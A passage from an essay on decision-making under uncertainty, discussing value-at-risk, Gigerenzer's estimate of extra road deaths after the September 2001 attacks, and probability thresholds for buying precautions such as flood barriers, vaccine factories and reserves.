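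Even a correct value-at-risk leaves out the size of the losses beyond the threshold, the same weakness that Taleb found in forecasting scores. Two banks with a value-at-risk of £100 million each look equally safe, even if one would lose £110 million in a disaster and the other £5 billion. A regulator could tell them apart by looking at the average loss beyond the threshold. But that average is harder to get right than value-at-risk, because it depends on the far tail of the distribution, where estimates are least reliable. A limit on total borrowing avoids this estimate but treats both banks alike.

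### Deaths on the road after September 2001

Gigerenzer does use probabilities when he has good records. After the attacks of September 2001, many Americans drove long distances instead of flying. In a 2006 study, he compared road deaths in each of the next twelve months with the usual number for that month in earlier years. He estimated that about 1,500 more people died on the roads because they avoided flying, roughly six times the number of passengers and crew killed on the four hijacked flights.

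The estimate relies on a stable baseline of about 42,000 road deaths a year in the United States at the time. In Knight's terms, dying on the road is a risk, because its probability can be estimated from past records. The estimated increase of 1,500 deaths is less than 4% of the yearly total, so other causes, such as weather or stress, could account for some of it. But the records would lead us to expect an increase, since they show that driving a long distance is much more dangerous than flying it.

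Nobody knew the probability of another hijacking, but travellers could still judge whether driving was safer than flying. Suppose, in round figures, that a 1,000-mile drive kills 1 driver in 100,000, and that American airlines make 25,000 flights a day. Driving would then be safer only if more than 1 flight in 100,000 killed everyone on board, which is more than one flight every four days. Travellers could be confident that terrorists would not destroy planes that often, even if they were very unsure how likely an attack was.

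Potential surprise is a much poorer guide here, as it was in the raffle. In late 2001, a fatal car crash and another hijacking both seemed perfectly possible, and either would kill the traveller. She needed frequencies to see that the car crash was far more likely.

### Choosing among dangers without probabilities

Defenders of expected loss can generalise from the drivers. Since nobody can prepare for every imaginable disaster, as Tetlock and colleagues pointed out, a government has to decide which dangers to prepare for first and when a precaution costs too much. They argue that it can't do this without some idea of how likely each danger is.

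Suppose a government is willing to spend £2 million to prevent one death, and is considering these three invented precautions:

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Deaths prevented if the disaster happens | Worth buying if the yearly chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood barrier | £20 million | 1,000 | 1% |
| Vaccine factory kept ready | £100 million | 50,000 | 0.1% |
| Asteroid defence | £100 million | 5 million | 0.001% |

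A government that considered only the worst possible outcome would prepare first for a catastrophic asteroid impact. Whether that is sensible depends on whether such an impact is likely to happen once in 10,000 years or once in 10 million, which astronomers can help estimate.

The last column can also help people who distrust precise probabilities, because the government only needs to know whether the chance is above or below the threshold. At least two pandemics since 1918 have killed more than 50,000 people in Britain, a rate of nearly 2% a year. This is a crude figure from very few cases, but it is almost twenty times the threshold for the vaccine factory, so only a very large error would change the decision. The flood barrier is a harder decision. If one expert puts the chance at 0.5% and another at 2%, the government has to choose between them or pay for more evidence.

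The thresholds depend on other estimates too. A vaccine factory might save 50,000 people in one pandemic and nobody in the next, if vaccines don't work against that virus. An official may be sure of the costs but guessing about the benefits, and a table like this one can make both look equally certain.

Another way to prepare is to buy things that help in many kinds of disaster. Spare hospital beds are useful after an explosion or in an epidemic, and a cash reserve helps a firm through a flood, a strike or a hazard that nobody has listed. This is probably the best practical response to Shackle's argument that the list of possible events is never complete. Planners still need probabilities, because money kept in reserve can't be spent on anything else, but they only have to estimate how likely they are to need the reserve for any reason. That is easier than estimating the chance of each cause,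 since a hospital can count how often it has run short of beds, whatever the cause.

A rule against risking ruin is simpler still, and a director can apply it without estimating the chance of a flood. But if the firm turns down every plant that could conceivably bankrupt it, she may not notice the profits it gives up, because it never earns them. The firm can also slowly lose its business to competitors who took the risk and survived.

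It is harder to decide how large the reserve should be. If the worst surprise in the firm's past 40 projects cost it £3 million, a reserve of £3 million would have been enough every time. To choose between a reserve of £5 million and one of £20 million, the directors have to judge how much worse the next surprise could be, and for a new kind of plant they can learn little about that from the old projects.
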